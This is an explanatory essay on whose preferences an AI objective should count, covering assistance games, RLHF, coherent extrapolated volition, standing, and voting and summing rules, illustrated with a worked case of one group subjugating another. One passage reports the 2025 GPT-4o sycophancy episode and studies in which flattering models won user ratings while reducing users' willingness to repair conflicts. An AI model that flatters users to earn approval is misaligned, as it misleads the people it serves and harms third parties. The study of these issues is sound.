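# Whose interests an AI objective should count, and what satisfying preferences can and cannot guarantee

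## What an objective built on human preferences consists of

The objective of an artificial intelligence (AI) system is the standard by which it ranks the actions open to it. A route planner, for example, ranks trips by length, and a chess program ranks moves by how much they raise its chance of winning. Designers have usually written these objectives themselves and left the machine to pursue them, an arrangement that Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, calls the standard model of AI. Russell objects to this model in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* because people can seldom state what they want completely and correctly. On the Future of Life Institute's *AI Alignment Podcast* (2019), he gave the example of asking a friend to fetch coffee. The friend knows not to kill for it or empty a bank account, but a machine whose only objective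 is to fetch the coffee lacks this background knowledge.

Many researchers have therefore proposed a more open instruction, which is to find out what people prefer and bring it about. This instruction is incomplete when people want different things, and the ways designers can complete it differ greatly in what they let one group do to another. Whether a given version can rule out one group subjugating another depends on the parts designers build it from.

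### Preferences, utility functions and principals

A person has a preference when they rank one outcome above another, for whatever reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) stresses that preferences are subjective and comparative. A preference belongs to somebody, so "Ana prefers X to Y" does not mean that X really is better. It also compares two items, so "Ana likes X" does not express a preference.

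A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes. These numbers can match a person's ranking exactly only if the ranking is complete (she can compare any two outcomes) and transitive (if she ranks X at least as high as Y, and Y at least as high as Z, then she ranks X at least as high as Z). Real people fall short of both conditions. For example, someone may be unable to say whether the destruction of the pyramids at Giza would be worse than the extinction of the giant panda, which makes her ranking incomplete.

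In their simplest use, the numbers show only the order of a person's preferences, so 2 and 1 are equivalent to 200 and 1. To measure how strongly a person prefers something, we can ask about gambles, a method that Frank Ramsey pioneered in the 1920s and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern refined in 1944. Suppose a woman ranks X above Y and Y above Z, and we set X at 10 and Z at 1. If she is indifferent between Y for certain and a gamble with five chances in nine of X and four in nine of Z, then Y has the same value as the gamble, (5/9 × 10) + (4/9 × 1) = 6. The top and bottom of the scale are still arbitrary, much as they are for Celsius and Fahrenheit. We can therefore use her numbers to compare the gaps in her own ranking, but not to compare her 6 with anyone else's.

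A principal is a party whose instructions or preferences designers build the AI system to serve. The term comes from economics, where the standard example is an employer (the principal) who must induce an employee (the agent) to work when the employee would rather not. Russell notes that the machine, unlike the employee, has no interests of its own, so designers don't have to give it an incentive to cooperate. A party is any person, group or other being whose interests the system's actions can affect. A pedestrian in a delivery robot's path, for example, is a party but not a principal. A party has standing if its interests enter the objective in their own right, so the pedestrian has no standing if the robot avoids hitting them only because its owner dislikes accidents.

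### From preferences to an objective

Russell's proposal in *Human Compatible* (2019) rests on three principles. The machine's only objective is to maximise the realisation of human preferences. It starts out uncertain about what those preferences are. Its ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour, which includes speech, silence, and everything people have written or filmed. Critics have read this as a plan to give machines one official morality. According to Noema's *Human-Compatible AI*, Russell replies that the machine is to learn whatever people prefer, and that he never proposed to install a single idealised value system, his own or anyone else's.

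The formal version is what Russell and his colleagues call an assistance game. It has two players, a human who knows the payoffs and a robot that must maximise them without knowing them. The robot starts with a probability distribution over what the human might want and revises it as it watches her act. She knows this, so she may act partly to teach it. Suppose the robot has a plan that, by its estimate, is equally likely to have a value of 10 or −20 for her. Going ahead has an expected value of −5, and doing nothing has a value of 0. If the robot announces the plan and leaves her free to switch it off, she lets the good plan run and stops the bad one, so the expected value is half of 10, or 5. A robot that was certain of its objective would expect no gain from waiting, and neither would one that could never learn more about her, because it would always act on the same average of the possible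 payoffs.

This property is attractive, but it protects only the person who controls the switch, because the two-player game includes nobody else. Russell's list of open problems includes extending the approach to many people, dealing with the preferences of evil individuals, comparing preferences between people, and accounting for changes in preferences. Learning preferences from behaviour is difficult even with one person, because the same conduct fits many combinations of aims and mistakes. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) cites a result by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann that, without assumptions about how people err, a machine cannot rule out the absurd hypothesis that they are systematically defeating their own preferences.

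Developers of language models use a cruder method, reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare two answers to the same request and pick the better one. A program then fits a reward function, in effect a utility function over answers, to those picks, and further training makes high-reward answers more likely. Fitting the reward function requires a theory of how picks relate to preferences. The usual one, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues explain, is Boltzmann rationality, under which the probability that a person makes choice *c* is proportional to exp(β × the expected utility of *c*), where β measures how reliably people follow their preferences. When β is 1, people pick an answer that is one point better about 73 per cent of the time. When β is 0, they pick at random, and as β grows, they almost always pick the better answer.

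Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is a much more ambitious objective, which Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed for an extremely powerful AI. The AI should do what people would agree in wanting if they knew more, had thought longer and were more the people they wish they were. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky 2004) illustrates the idea with a man named Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, when the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would follow his request but wouldn't get him the diamond. CEV extends this reasoning to humankind. It weighs how strong and clear people's preferences are as well as how many people hold them, so a strong and clear preference of 10 per cent of humanity might offset a weak and muddled one of 60 per cent. Yudkowsky also asks for less agreement to prevent something than to bring about something specific. Where people's extrapolated wishes don't converge,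 the AI leaves the matter alone. In an example from Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, the AI would save people from a machine trying to turn them into paperclips but would stay out of their disagreements over pizza toppings.

### Which preferences the objective tracks

Russell's machine, the reward function and CEV all use preferences, but not the same ones. A preference about one's own welfare ranks options by how good they are for oneself. An all-things-considered preference ranks them by everything that matters to a person, including other people, promises and ideas of justice. The two can conflict. For example, a rich voter may favour a higher tax while knowing that it will leave her worse off. Economists mostly mean the all-things-considered kind, because it determines what people choose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, drawing on the economist Amartya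 Sen, points out that preferences therefore cannot be tied tightly to choice and to welfare at once. A machine that learns well from behaviour will learn what people choose, and may therefore help them do things that leave them worse off.

An elicited preference is whatever a particular procedure draws out of people, such as a click, a thumbs-up or a quick choice between two answers. It may not match their welfare or their considered view. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT, flatter users, validate their doubts and fuel their anger. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. Its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists among the likely causes a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. The update had done well in trials with a small number of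 users before release, apparently because they liked the model. OpenAI had made several changes at once and its assessment was early, so the episode does not show how much the ratings contributed.

Controlled experiments separate the two more clearly. Researchers call a model *sycophantic* if it agrees with and flatters its user. In one study in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people held short conversations with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging system, then chose one to go on talking to. The sycophantic system won 54.6 per cent of the choices, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to report that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to report that it gave the most useful advice. Their preference for pleasant company is still real, and this result by itself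 doesn't show harm. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports that participants who discussed a personal conflict with a sycophantic model rated its answers higher and trusted it more than participants with a non-sycophantic one did. They were also less willing to repair the conflict, by 28 per cent in a hypothetical chat and 10 per cent in a live one. A system trained on their ratings would learn to be more sycophantic, which would do some harm to the other people in these conflicts.

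The most important distinction for subjugation is between self-regarding and other-regarding preferences. A self-regarding preference is about one's own life and goods. An other-regarding preference is about how other people fare or behave, and it can be kind, as when parents want their children to thrive, or hostile, as when bigots want their neighbours kept down. A complete record of someone's all-things-considered preferences contains both sorts, and a utility function blends them into one number. Nobody can tell from that number alone whether a man likes an outcome because he gets a house or because he sees his rival lose one.

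### What counts as subjugation

From here on, "subjugation" means an outcome in which one party controls another, overrides its basic interests, and leaves it no effective say and no way out. Slavery in ancient Rome is a clear historical example. Pettit (2026) recalls in *Domination and Subordination* that the Romans used *dominatio* for the relationship that made a slave dependent on a master. The master could set the slave's work and punish him, and the slave had no say in either and could not leave unless the master freed him.

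Political philosophers use the related word *domination* more broadly. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018), the neorepublicans, an influential school, hold that a slave suffers domination even if his master is too kind or too lazy ever to interfere, because the master could. Subjugation, as used here, requires that someone's basic interests actually lose out, so an objective that ruled it out might still permit domination by a kind master. Anyone who thinks such a master wrongs his slaves will want a stricter test.

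### The running case

The example used throughout is an AI system that acts for a society of 100 people, 60 in group A and 40 in group B. The system can bring about one of two outcomes, Equality or Rule. Under Equality, neither group controls the other. Under Rule, A controls B. Members of A decide where members of B live and work, and members of B can neither vote nor leave. There are two separate cases. In one, the system chooses between Equality and a mild version of Rule, and in the other, between Equality and a strong version. The two versions differ only in how much A gains.

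| Outcome | Score of each person in A (60 people) | Score of each person in B (40 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Equality | 6 | 6 |
| Rule, mild case | 7 | 1 |
| Rule, strong case | 10 | 1 |

The scores are utilities in the sense of the gambles above. Suppose a member of A would also score 1 if B ruled instead. In the strong case, she would give up guaranteed Equality for a gamble between A ruling and B ruling if A's chance were better than five in nine. In the mild case, it would have to be better than five in six. The table does not show whether members of A prefer Rule for the extra goods or for the pleasure of command. A score of 1 does not by itself imply subjugation, since a famine could also reduce people to that score. Rule is subjugation because A controls B, which is stated in the description of the outcome but not in the scores.

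The case assumes that a point means the same for everybody, so that scores can be compared between people. If we multiplied every score in group B by ten, so that its members had 60 under Equality and 10 under Rule, each of them would rank the outcomes and accept gambles exactly as before, but any total over the whole society would change. Preferences alone therefore cannot settle which set of numbers is right. Some methods of combining preferences need the assumption and others do not.

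An objective for this AI system has six parts for its designers to settle:

1. Who is counted. The objective might take in all 100 people or only those in A, and it might give standing to beings who appear nowhere in the table, such as animals or people not yet born.
2. The aggregation rule, a procedure that turns many people's preferences into one ranking or choice. List, in *Social Choice Theory*, describes the general task as turning individual inputs into collective outputs. A majority vote between Equality and Rule uses only the order of each person's two scores, whereas a sum also uses their size.
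3. The fallback point, which is what each party gets if they reach no agreement. Bargains are measured from it, so it matters whether failed talks would leave the society at Equality, at Rule, or somewhere worse than either.
4. The filter on preferences. If part of A's score comes from the pleasure of commanding B, designers may decline to count that part. Philosophers call this laundering preferences.
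5. How people come by their preferences. Members of B who have lived under Rule for long enough may stop minding it, and so acquire an adaptive preference, one that has shrunk or shifted to fit the options a person has left. An AI system could also cause such shifts itself, and Russell warns against giving it any incentive to make people easier to satisfy.
6. Outside limits. A side constraint is a limit that the AI may not cross however much preference satisfaction crossing it would bring. A constraint against subjugation would strike Rule off the list before anyone looked at the scores.

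## Who is counted

The designers of a preference-based objective must decide whose preferences to include before the system reads any of them. Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, treats this as one of three decisions in every such design. Standing is who or what belongs to the group. Measurement is how the system finds out what each member values, for example through votes, surveys, purchases or brain scans. Aggregation is how the system combines these values. Baum uses "standing" a little more narrowly than the previous section did, to mean having one's ethical views included. A cow has interests but perhaps no ethical views, so it could have standing in the previous section's sense but not in Baum's.

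Baum argues that designers who hope to avoid ethical choices by building a system that learns its values from society must still decide who has standing, because the system needs a group to learn from and that starting group shapes every later revision. In the United States and other countries, women first got the vote when men voted to give it to them. The same procedure would have let the men refuse. An AI system that asks group A whether group B should count will likewise get A's answer. In *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, Baum and Slavkovik (2025; a different Baum) similarly argue that combining people's views only moves a design's moral choices, often to a place where they are hard to see.

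### Standing in the running case

Suppose the AI system adds up the scores of everyone who has standing and picks the outcome with the higher total. If only A has standing, B's fall from 6 to 1 does not affect the total, and the system picks Rule in both cases.

The designers could also count B at a reduced weight, *w*. In the mild case, Rule gives the 60 members of A one extra point each, a gain of 60. The 40 members of B lose five points each, which the system counts as a loss of 200 × *w*. Rule therefore wins when *w* is below 0.3. In the strong case, A gains 240 points, so Rule wins whenever *w* is below 1.2, which includes full weight (*w* = 1).

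| Who has standing | Mild case: Equality against Rule | Strong case: Equality against Rule |
|---|---|---|
| A only | 360 against 420 | 360 against 600 |
| A fully, B at half weight | 480 against 440 | 480 against 620 |
| A and B equally | 600 against 460 | 600 against 640 |

Under this rule, A may subjugate B for any gain if B's interests are not counted. Counting them raises the gain A needs, but in the strong case A gains enough for the rule to allow subjugation even when B's interests get full weight.

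### The operator alone, or everyone affected

The narrowest objective counts only the interests of the person or firm that runs the system. Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, call a system directly aligned if it pursues goals consistent with its operator's, regardless of its effects on other people. They call it socially aligned if its goals are consistent with those of society, taking into account the welfare of everyone it affects. In one of their examples, a man named Mark builds a recommendation model to maximise engagement on a social network, and the model increases political polarisation. If this dismays Mark, direct alignment has failed, because he gave the model too narrow a goal. If he learns of it and carries on, the model is doing what he wants, but social alignment has failed.

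There is a reasonable case for serving the operator alone. People delegate tasks to further their own aims, and one person's aims are easier to learn than a society's. The law can then protect everyone else, since the rules that bind operators also limit what they may do with their machines. For example, a civilian may not program a robot to kill. Korinek and Balwit point out that this arrangement is enough only if the operator obeys the rules and the system carries out the operator's goals faithfully. The rules can also lag behind the technology. When surveillance needed a lot of labour, governments could watch only a few people, so a legal limit on mass surveillance would have been redundant. AI greatly reduced the labour needed, which made the limit necessary. Developers now publish their own rules about how their systems should treat third parties. But if one party both operates the system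 and writes the laws, no outside rule protects everyone else.

A kind operator would help, because a system that served a perfect altruist would in effect count everyone. In Korinek and Balwit's terms, a perfect altruist gives another person's welfare as much weight as her own. They add that she would become a dictator as soon as her idea of society's preferences differed from its actual preferences, and that this danger is serious where no democratic process can correct her.

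The case for counting everyone affected starts from the common intuition that people should have a say in decisions that affect them. Economists would call the effects on outsiders externalities, which Korinek and Balwit define as effects a system has on others without their agreement and without compensation from whoever benefits. They want systems to take these effects into account but not necessarily to eliminate them, since an AI system that displaces some jobs may still be worth having. For B, this means full weight, which blocks Rule in the mild case and allows it in the strong one. Korinek and Balwit acknowledge that such a formula can miss moral considerations that do not concern outcomes.

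It is also unclear who counts as "everyone affected". Baum (2024), in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, points to two principles from the philosophy of democracy. The all-affected principle gives standing to anyone a decision affects, and the all-subjected principle gives it to anyone subject to the decision. The two differ in the case of self-driving cars. In the 2020 paper, Baum cites a study that found a 13 per cent variation in energy efficiency per mile depending on how designers programmed the car. Across a global fleet, this would affect people who live far from any of the cars and are not subject to their decisions in any ordinary sense. B would have standing under either principle, because the system's choice affects B's members and places them under A's command.

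The larger the group, the less its members agree on. Three people may all rank one option above two others and still disagree about which of those two is worse. Korinek and Balwit call the rankings people agree on a partial ordering, and they would have a socially aligned system follow it. LaCroix (2026) is more pessimistic, arguing in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* that if "human values" means the specific preferences everyone shares, there are effectively none. Korinek and Balwit avoid this result by requiring only near-universal agreement, and their example is avoiding human extinction.

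This standard still depends on where the designers draw the boundary. Korinek and Balwit describe a company whose system serves its workers, shareholders and suppliers at a rival company's expense. The system is socially aligned at the level of the company. By the same reasoning, a system that imposed Rule could be socially aligned at the level of A. LaCroix expects the most consequential failures where the people who build, run or use a system are not the people who live with its effects. Predictive policing programs, for example, learn from arrest records, which measure police activity better than they measure crime, so they send more police to neighbourhoods that were already heavily policed. This leads to more arrests, and the residents are the least able to get the model corrected.

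### All living humans

Yudkowsky's CEV extrapolates the wishes of all humans alive now. Arbital defends this choice partly as fairness, since extrapolating only one's friends would wrong everybody else. It also argues strategically that people need to agree on a target before anyone builds the machine, and that "everyone alive" is a Schelling point, an option that stands out enough for people to converge on it without negotiating. Someone who wants the AI to follow her extrapolated wishes but not other people's has little to offer those whose support she needs, whereas they can all accept a proposal that includes everyone.

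The base includes young children and uncontacted tribes, who could not bargain for a place. Arbital gives four reasons for including them: ignoring powerless living people seems unfair, they will live in the resulting future, their relatives might take offence at their exclusion, and including them keeps the boundary simple. The base leaves out the dead because the living can still include them if the extrapolated wishes of the living favour it.

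One commenter on the same page doubts that "everyone alive, equally" stands out as much as Yudkowsky thinks. A rich woman might propose weights based on current influence, and a traditionalist might propose equal weight for everyone who has ever lived. Equal weighting would also greatly reduce the influence of almost every researcher, investor and regulator involved, so it seems poorly suited to preventing a conflict among them. This is a good objection to the strategic argument, but it doesn't affect the argument from fairness.

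Even among humans, designers have to decide whether to count everybody. Baum considers leaving out violent psychopaths, just as some democracies disenfranchise convicted felons. Somebody would have to define who is excluded, and ideas of madness have changed a great deal over time. Excluding children would leave out more people, since about a quarter of humanity is under 15. If designers may exclude people as unfit, a ruling group can exclude its subjects by calling them unfit.

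Arbital gives three reasons for leaving other mammals out of the base. First, if nearly all of us would conclude on reflection that mammals matter, our extrapolated wishes will protect them anyway, whereas including them from the start could make a mistake permanent. Second, animals' extrapolated wishes might be very strange. The animals might outvote us and choose a world in which some of them become god-emperors who rule over other, suffering animals. Third, if someone wants animals protected and most others don't care, it is fair to the others that she use up some of her own influence on it.

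Arbital's article concedes that the points about error and strange wishes would equally support extrapolating only the people who contributed to the project. Those people could also claim that, by their own extrapolated wishes, they would want to look after everyone else if everyone else deserves it. This leaves the argument from fairness, which Arbital supports by noting that mammals are not sponsoring the project, allowing it to proceed or getting angry about it. That makes being counted depend on the ability to object, which subjugated groups lack. Arbital does not apply this test to uncontacted tribes, but one of its reasons for including them, that they will live in the resulting future, also applies to many animals.

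### Protection through other people's concern

The argument about mammals assumes that a group can be protected without being counted if enough of those who are counted care about it. Arbital argues that people who oppose cruelty to animals could prevent it without controlling CEV. Few people would gain much from hurting animals in a world with superintelligence, so a small minority that felt strongly should be enough to prevent it.

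In the running case, this depends heavily on the size of the gain. Suppose only A has standing, but some of its members care about B. All things considered, each of these carers scores Rule five points below Equality, as a member of B would. In the mild case, everyone else in A gains one point from Rule, so ten carers produce a tie, with 50 points on each side, and 11 are enough to block Rule. In the strong case, the others gain four points each, and blocking Rule takes 27 carers out of 60. These figures assume that the system counts strength of feeling. In a majority vote within A, 31 carers would be needed to defeat Rule in either case.

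People's concern for outsiders also varies with who the outsiders are. Baum thinks that excluding children may not matter hugely if their parents have standing, because parents invest heavily in their children's success. He is much less confident about future generations, since people typically value future events less than present ones. He cites 41 studies of this tendency, which found discount rates from −6 per cent to infinity, partly because researchers measured them differently. A negative rate makes a future gain worth more than a present one, and an infinite rate makes it worth nothing. If future people depended on our concern, they might therefore get a great deal or nothing, depending on which measurement the designers chose.

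Arbital itself describes a case in which concern would not be enough, the "selfish bastards" problem. Suppose 90 per cent of people, even after extrapolation, would endorse a world in which they had rights but could create artificial people and hurt them. Suppose also that they would gain so much from this that the objections of the other 10 per cent could not outweigh it. Yudkowsky suggests a check in several stages:

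1. The AI works out what everyone's extrapolated wishes would choose.
2. It works out the extrapolated wishes of the project's contributors, weighted by contribution, and uses them only to accept or reject the result.
3. If they reject it, the AI starts again from all living humans but drops those parts of their extrapolated decision-making that would act without concern for others if they had unchecked power.
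4. The contributors' wishes decide again, and if they reject this result too, the AI shuts down safely.

This check lets the contributors veto an outcome but not choose it. It would also remove some of the indifference that causes the problem. But the artificial people still have no standing, so the check protects them only if the contributors care what happens to them. Like the slave of a kind master, a group in this position may fare well, but only while those with standing continue to care. An objective that ignored every preference about how other people fare would remove this protection too.

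### Future people, animals and AI systems

The argument for giving future people standing is that they are helpless to influence our choices and could vastly outnumber us, since Earth should remain habitable for a few billion years. An AI system that served only the present generation could help it use up resources and leave later generations to cope. An older democratic view, which Baum quotes from the economist Stephen Marglin, holds that a government should reflect only the preferences of its present members.

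Another difficulty is that the system's decisions affect which people will exist in the future, and counting possible beings gives it a reason to create them. Baum discusses posthumans, people greatly enhanced by technology. Humanity might prefer to stay as it is, and a survey he cites found that most Americans opposed a range of enhancements. But if posthumans who do not yet exist had standing, their desire to exist would weigh against our desire to remain human.

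Many animals can suffer, and how an AI treats them could depend on whether it counts their interests. Baum's example is a robot that manages livestock. If it learned its values only from people, it could perpetuate the cruelty of factory farming. It could even make the cruelty worse if it replaced farmhands who feel some empathy for the animals and followed the priorities of farm managers instead. If it also learned from the animals, it might find ways to treat them better without reducing food production. If better treatment conflicted with food production, it might reduce production or even conclude that the animals should go free. People would disagree about whether that possibility is a reason to give animals standing or a reason not to.

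A. R. Moret's 2023 proposal for a "sentientist" CEV would take sentient non-humans into account, whereas Yudkowsky's version extrapolates only living humans. Baum cites it among recent works on how to include nonhumans. Designers could also count animals' welfare without extrapolating their wishes, by treating a pig's suffering as a loss in the total but giving the pig no vote on the future. The worry on Arbital about animal god-emperors would not apply to this version. The designers would still have to decide how much weight to give the pig's suffering.

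Whether AI systems should have standing depends partly on what they turn out to be. Baum reports that the legal scholar F. Patrick Hubbard proposes granting legal standing to an AI with complex interaction skills, self-consciousness and the ability to pursue group benefits. Baum thinks the bar for moral standing should be lower, because a party to a moral decision does not have to function in a courtroom. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argues instead that nobody should build machines with a claim to standing, and that machines should remain expendable tools. This would avoid the problem, but Baum notes that it might mean giving up some of the most capable systems. People who built systems with a claim to standing and then denied it to them would create a group in B's position.

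### Speaking for those who cannot speak

Future people and animals such as cows cannot answer a survey. A system could observe a cow's behaviour or scan its brain, but Baum points out that the designers would need sweeping assumptions to turn the results into values. Future people do not exist yet, so a system cannot observe them at all. The remaining option is a proxy, someone who tries to describe what the absent party would want. Some voting systems already allow proxies when a member cannot attend, and some writers have proposed representatives for future generations in present-day democracies.

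A proxy can be mistaken or have interests of its own. Suppose B has full standing but cannot report its scores, so A reports them on its behalf. In the mild case, Equality has a total of 600, and Rule has 420 from A plus 40 times the score A reports for each member of B. Rule wins if A reports a score above 4.5 instead of the true score of 1. A could do this sincerely, since people who live comfortably under an arrangement may believe that others don't mind it much. B's protection would then depend on A's reports, despite B's full standing.

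Baum suggests that the ethical views of AI systems might be easier to measure, because designers could try to infer them from source code. This looks optimistic for neural networks, which, as LaCroix observes, encode what they have learned across millions or billions of parameters in a form that people largely cannot read.

### Parties who can be copied

Counting a wider group raises a second technical problem because some of its members could multiply very quickly. Yampolskiy pointed out that people can copy AI systems in large numbers. If each copy has standing and an equal say, the copies can easily outweigh humans. Bacteria would also outweigh us if they were counted the same way, but Baum notes that only AI could combine such numbers with intelligence at or above the human level.

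In the running case, suppose that A and B both have full standing and that A runs copies of an AI system that shares its tastes. In the mild case, Rule gives B 200 fewer points than Equality and A 60 more, so its total is 140 points lower before the copies are counted. Each copy scores 6 under Equality and 7 under Rule, so 141 copies are enough for Rule to win. B's members still have full standing, but their scores no longer prevent this outcome.

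Baum describes the result as a dilemma between disenfranchising the AI systems and disenfranchising everyone else. He compares excluding AI systems merely because they would win the vote to apartheid South Africa, where a white minority disenfranchised the black majority. The comparison assumes that the copies are separate beings, each with its own interests, and not a single individual counted many times.

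One compromise is to give all the copies together a fixed share of the total. This keeps the copies from outvoting humans but leaves the copies poorly protected. If 10,000 copies together had the weight of one person, subjugating all of them would raise the total whenever humans gained more from it than a single copy lost. Weighting parties by intelligence has a similar drawback. Some people would give animals less of a vote because humans are more cognitively sophisticated, but as Baum observes, the same argument would give humans less of a vote than a superintelligent AI.

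### Manipulating the count

When an AI system acts on a population's values, anyone who wants to control the system has a reason to change the population or its values. Baum distinguishes manipulation of the system's design from manipulation after deployment. Designers can count only their allies' values, measure values with loaded questions, or combine votes in gerrymandered groups. Once the system is in use, outsiders can change who is counted by killing their rivals, or change what their rivals value by forcibly assimilating them.

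In his starkest example, one country invests in AI and builds a powerful system that will follow the values of all living humans. Another country invests in weapons, kills everyone in the first, and leaves the system with only its own people's values to follow. The system works as its designers intended, and its rule for standing rewards the killing. In the running case, with A and B counted equally, 12 members of B are enough for a tie in the mild case. If A killed 29 of B's 40 members, the remaining 11 could not prevent Rule.

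Less drastic methods are more common in politics. White Americans, including members of the Ku Klux Klan, used violence to keep Black Americans from voting. Many countries have used forced sterilisation to limit the size of some groups. Baum adds that past killings already bias any count of the living. Indigenous peoples would make up a much larger share of humanity if they had not suffered genocide, and they tend to value nonhumans and future generations more than other populations do. The size of this effect is uncertain, partly because imported diseases also killed many people.

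Baum's evidence comes from human politics. He acknowledges that few AI systems of this kind exist, that most are used for research, and that states may be reluctant to start a war merely to influence one. He expects states to be more tempted as the systems become more powerful. If mass-produced AI systems had standing, there would also be an easier way to exert influence, since one cyberattack might change the values of many of them at once.

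These manipulations are difficult to forbid from within the objective. Some attempts to change the count are acceptable, such as the women's suffrage movement and moral education. Baum considers three grounds for calling a manipulation bad. The society's existing procedures may already oppose it, as most do by outlawing murder. It may make standing, measurement or aggregation worse. Or it may be wrong according to an ethical theory that doesn't depend on collective choice. If standing belongs to all living adults, killing someone does not break the rule for standing, because the victim is no longer a living adult. In an authoritarian country whose laws did not come from any collective procedure, only the independent ethical theory would condemn the killing.

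Baum concludes that AI ethics should not rely on collective choice alone. He suggests, among other options, a hybrid system that mainly maximises the total welfare people experience and follows society's values when doing so doesn't reduce the total by much. If the scores in the running case measured experienced welfare, this hybrid would reject Rule in the mild case, but its main standard would favour Rule in the strong case, by 640 to 600.

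## Combining preferences by votes and sums

In the strong case, B's members had full standing, but the system still chose Rule because it added up everyone's scores and A gained more than B lost. A short argument shows that no method of combining preferences can always prevent subjugation, whatever people prefer, and also meet two conditions that most designers would want.

1. The procedure accepts any pattern of preferences, so it yields a choice whatever people turn out to want.
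2. If everyone prefers one outcome to all the others, the procedure chooses that outcome.
3. For any outcome, however bad, there is a possible pattern in which everyone prefers it to all the others. For example, all 100 people could prefer Rule, including the 40 whom it would subjugate.
4. By the first condition the procedure accepts this pattern, and by the second it chooses the outcome.

Votes and sums both count all preferences and grant every unanimous wish, so every outcome has some pattern of preferences that leads to it. Designers who want to guarantee that an outcome never happens have to refuse to count some preferences or refuse to grant some unanimous wishes.

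The argument shows only that a bad choice is possible. Such a choice may never occur, because it requires B's own members to prefer Rule, and a defender of preference satisfaction can reply that real people do not unanimously want Rule. A choice that B's members oppose is the more pressing danger, and procedures for combining preferences differ greatly in how much opposition they override.

Cederborg's *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* gives the example of Dave, who likes to crack his knuckles and wants to keep liking it. Billions of other people want the AI to change him so that he stops liking it. Everyone feels equally strongly, and nobody cares about autonomy or thinks that the change would violate Dave's rights. An AI that does what the group wants will change Dave. Cederborg concludes that a safe AI must give each person meaningful influence over its goals concerning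 them, and that an AI that does what a group wants cannot do this. The second conclusion follows if the group's wishes are the AI's only guide. Designers could instead let the group decide most matters and leave each person's character to that person, but Cederborg would no longer describe the result as an AI that does what a group wants.

### Pareto optimality

Economists often require a collective choice to be at least Pareto-optimal, meaning that no alternative would be better for one person without being worse for another. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) applies this test to an AI's policy, which is its plan for what to do in each situation it might face.

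One person's rule over everyone else passes the test if that person prefers it to every alternative, because any change would make the ruler worse off. In the running case, Equality and Rule both pass, because moving from either to the other makes one group worse off. The test excludes only outcomes where a change could make someone better off and no one worse off, such as a version of Rule in which A's members scored 5 and would also be better off under Equality.

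Critch and Russell prove that, if the AI can choose between policies at random, the Pareto-optimal policies are those that maximise some weighted sum of the principals' expected utilities. The weights must be zero or more and add up to 1. The one-person dictatorship gives the ruler a weight of 1 and everyone else a weight of 0. Pareto optimality therefore does not restrict how power is distributed among the principals.

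A stricter requirement would allow the AI to make only Pareto improvements, changes that leave nobody worse off and someone better off. This would prevent a move from Equality to Rule, but if the society started at Rule, it would also prevent a move to Equality. Cederborg argues that in a population of billions, the requirement would leave a powerful AI with no permitted actions, because anything it did, including nothing, would make things worse for someone. Whether inaction counts as making someone worse off depends on the point of comparison, which matters a great deal in bargaining.

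### Majorities

The Condorcet criterion, from voting theory, requires a voting system to choose any option that would beat every other option in a one-on-one vote. Cederborg considers a powerful AI that meets this criterion and acts for billions of people, 51 per cent of whom agree about everything. All else being equal, this majority would mildly like the AI to hurt the other 49 per cent as much as possible. That outcome wins every one-on-one vote, so the AI must choose it, even though the minority's opposition is much stronger than the majority's preference. Letting people vote on lotteries over outcomes, as in a variant by Scott Garrabrant, does not help, because the winning lottery gives the majority's favourite outcome a probability of 1.

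Cederborg explains why this problem is less severe in ordinary politics. Elected officials have limited powers, and no government can suddenly oppress 49 per cent of the population without loss or risk. A majority with only a slight wish to persecute the rest will not vote for a policy that would lead to civil war. A sufficiently powerful AI would remove that deterrent. Making the result of the vote uncertain would again give the majority a reason to negotiate, but negotiation favours people who threaten harm.

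In the running case, Rule wins by 60 votes to 40 in both versions, and it would still win if each member of A gained only a hundredth of a point. Equality would win by 51 to 49 if 11 members of A voted with B. Real majorities rarely agree about everything, so a minority can often win over some of the majority's members by offering them a better deal on another issue. B's members have nothing to offer here, because the system can choose only between Equality and Rule.

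### Harsanyi's theorem

A sum takes account of how much people gain and lose. By the middle of the twentieth century, many economists had given up the idea of social welfare as a sum of individual utilities, because they doubted that anyone could measure and compare such utilities. John Harsanyi revived it in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955). Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, states his aggregation theorem with three premises about lotteries, which assign probabilities to outcomes:

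- Each person's ranking of lotteries obeys the axioms of expected utility theory, so that it can be represented by numbers derived from gambles.
- The overall ranking, which the AI would follow, obeys the same axioms.
- If one lottery is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall. If it is also better for someone, it is better overall. (This is a Pareto condition.)

Given these premises, the overall ranking must match a weighted sum of people's utilities, with a positive weight for each person. Under the Pareto condition, the overall value of a lottery depends only on each person's expected utility. Under the expected utility axioms, a 50-50 lottery between two outcomes is worth the average of the two. Each unit of a person's utility must therefore add the same amount to the overall value, and that amount is the person's weight.

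Together, these harmless-looking premises can require an AI to rank subjugation above equality. Suppose each ruler in the strong case scores 12 instead of 10, and B could equally well rule A. A coin flip to decide which group rules gives everyone an expected score of (12 + 1)/2 = 6.5, compared with 6 under Equality. Everyone prefers the coin flip, so the AI must rank it above Equality. The value of the coin flip is the average of the values of its two results, so the AI must also rank at least one of those results above Equality, even though one group subjugates the other in both.

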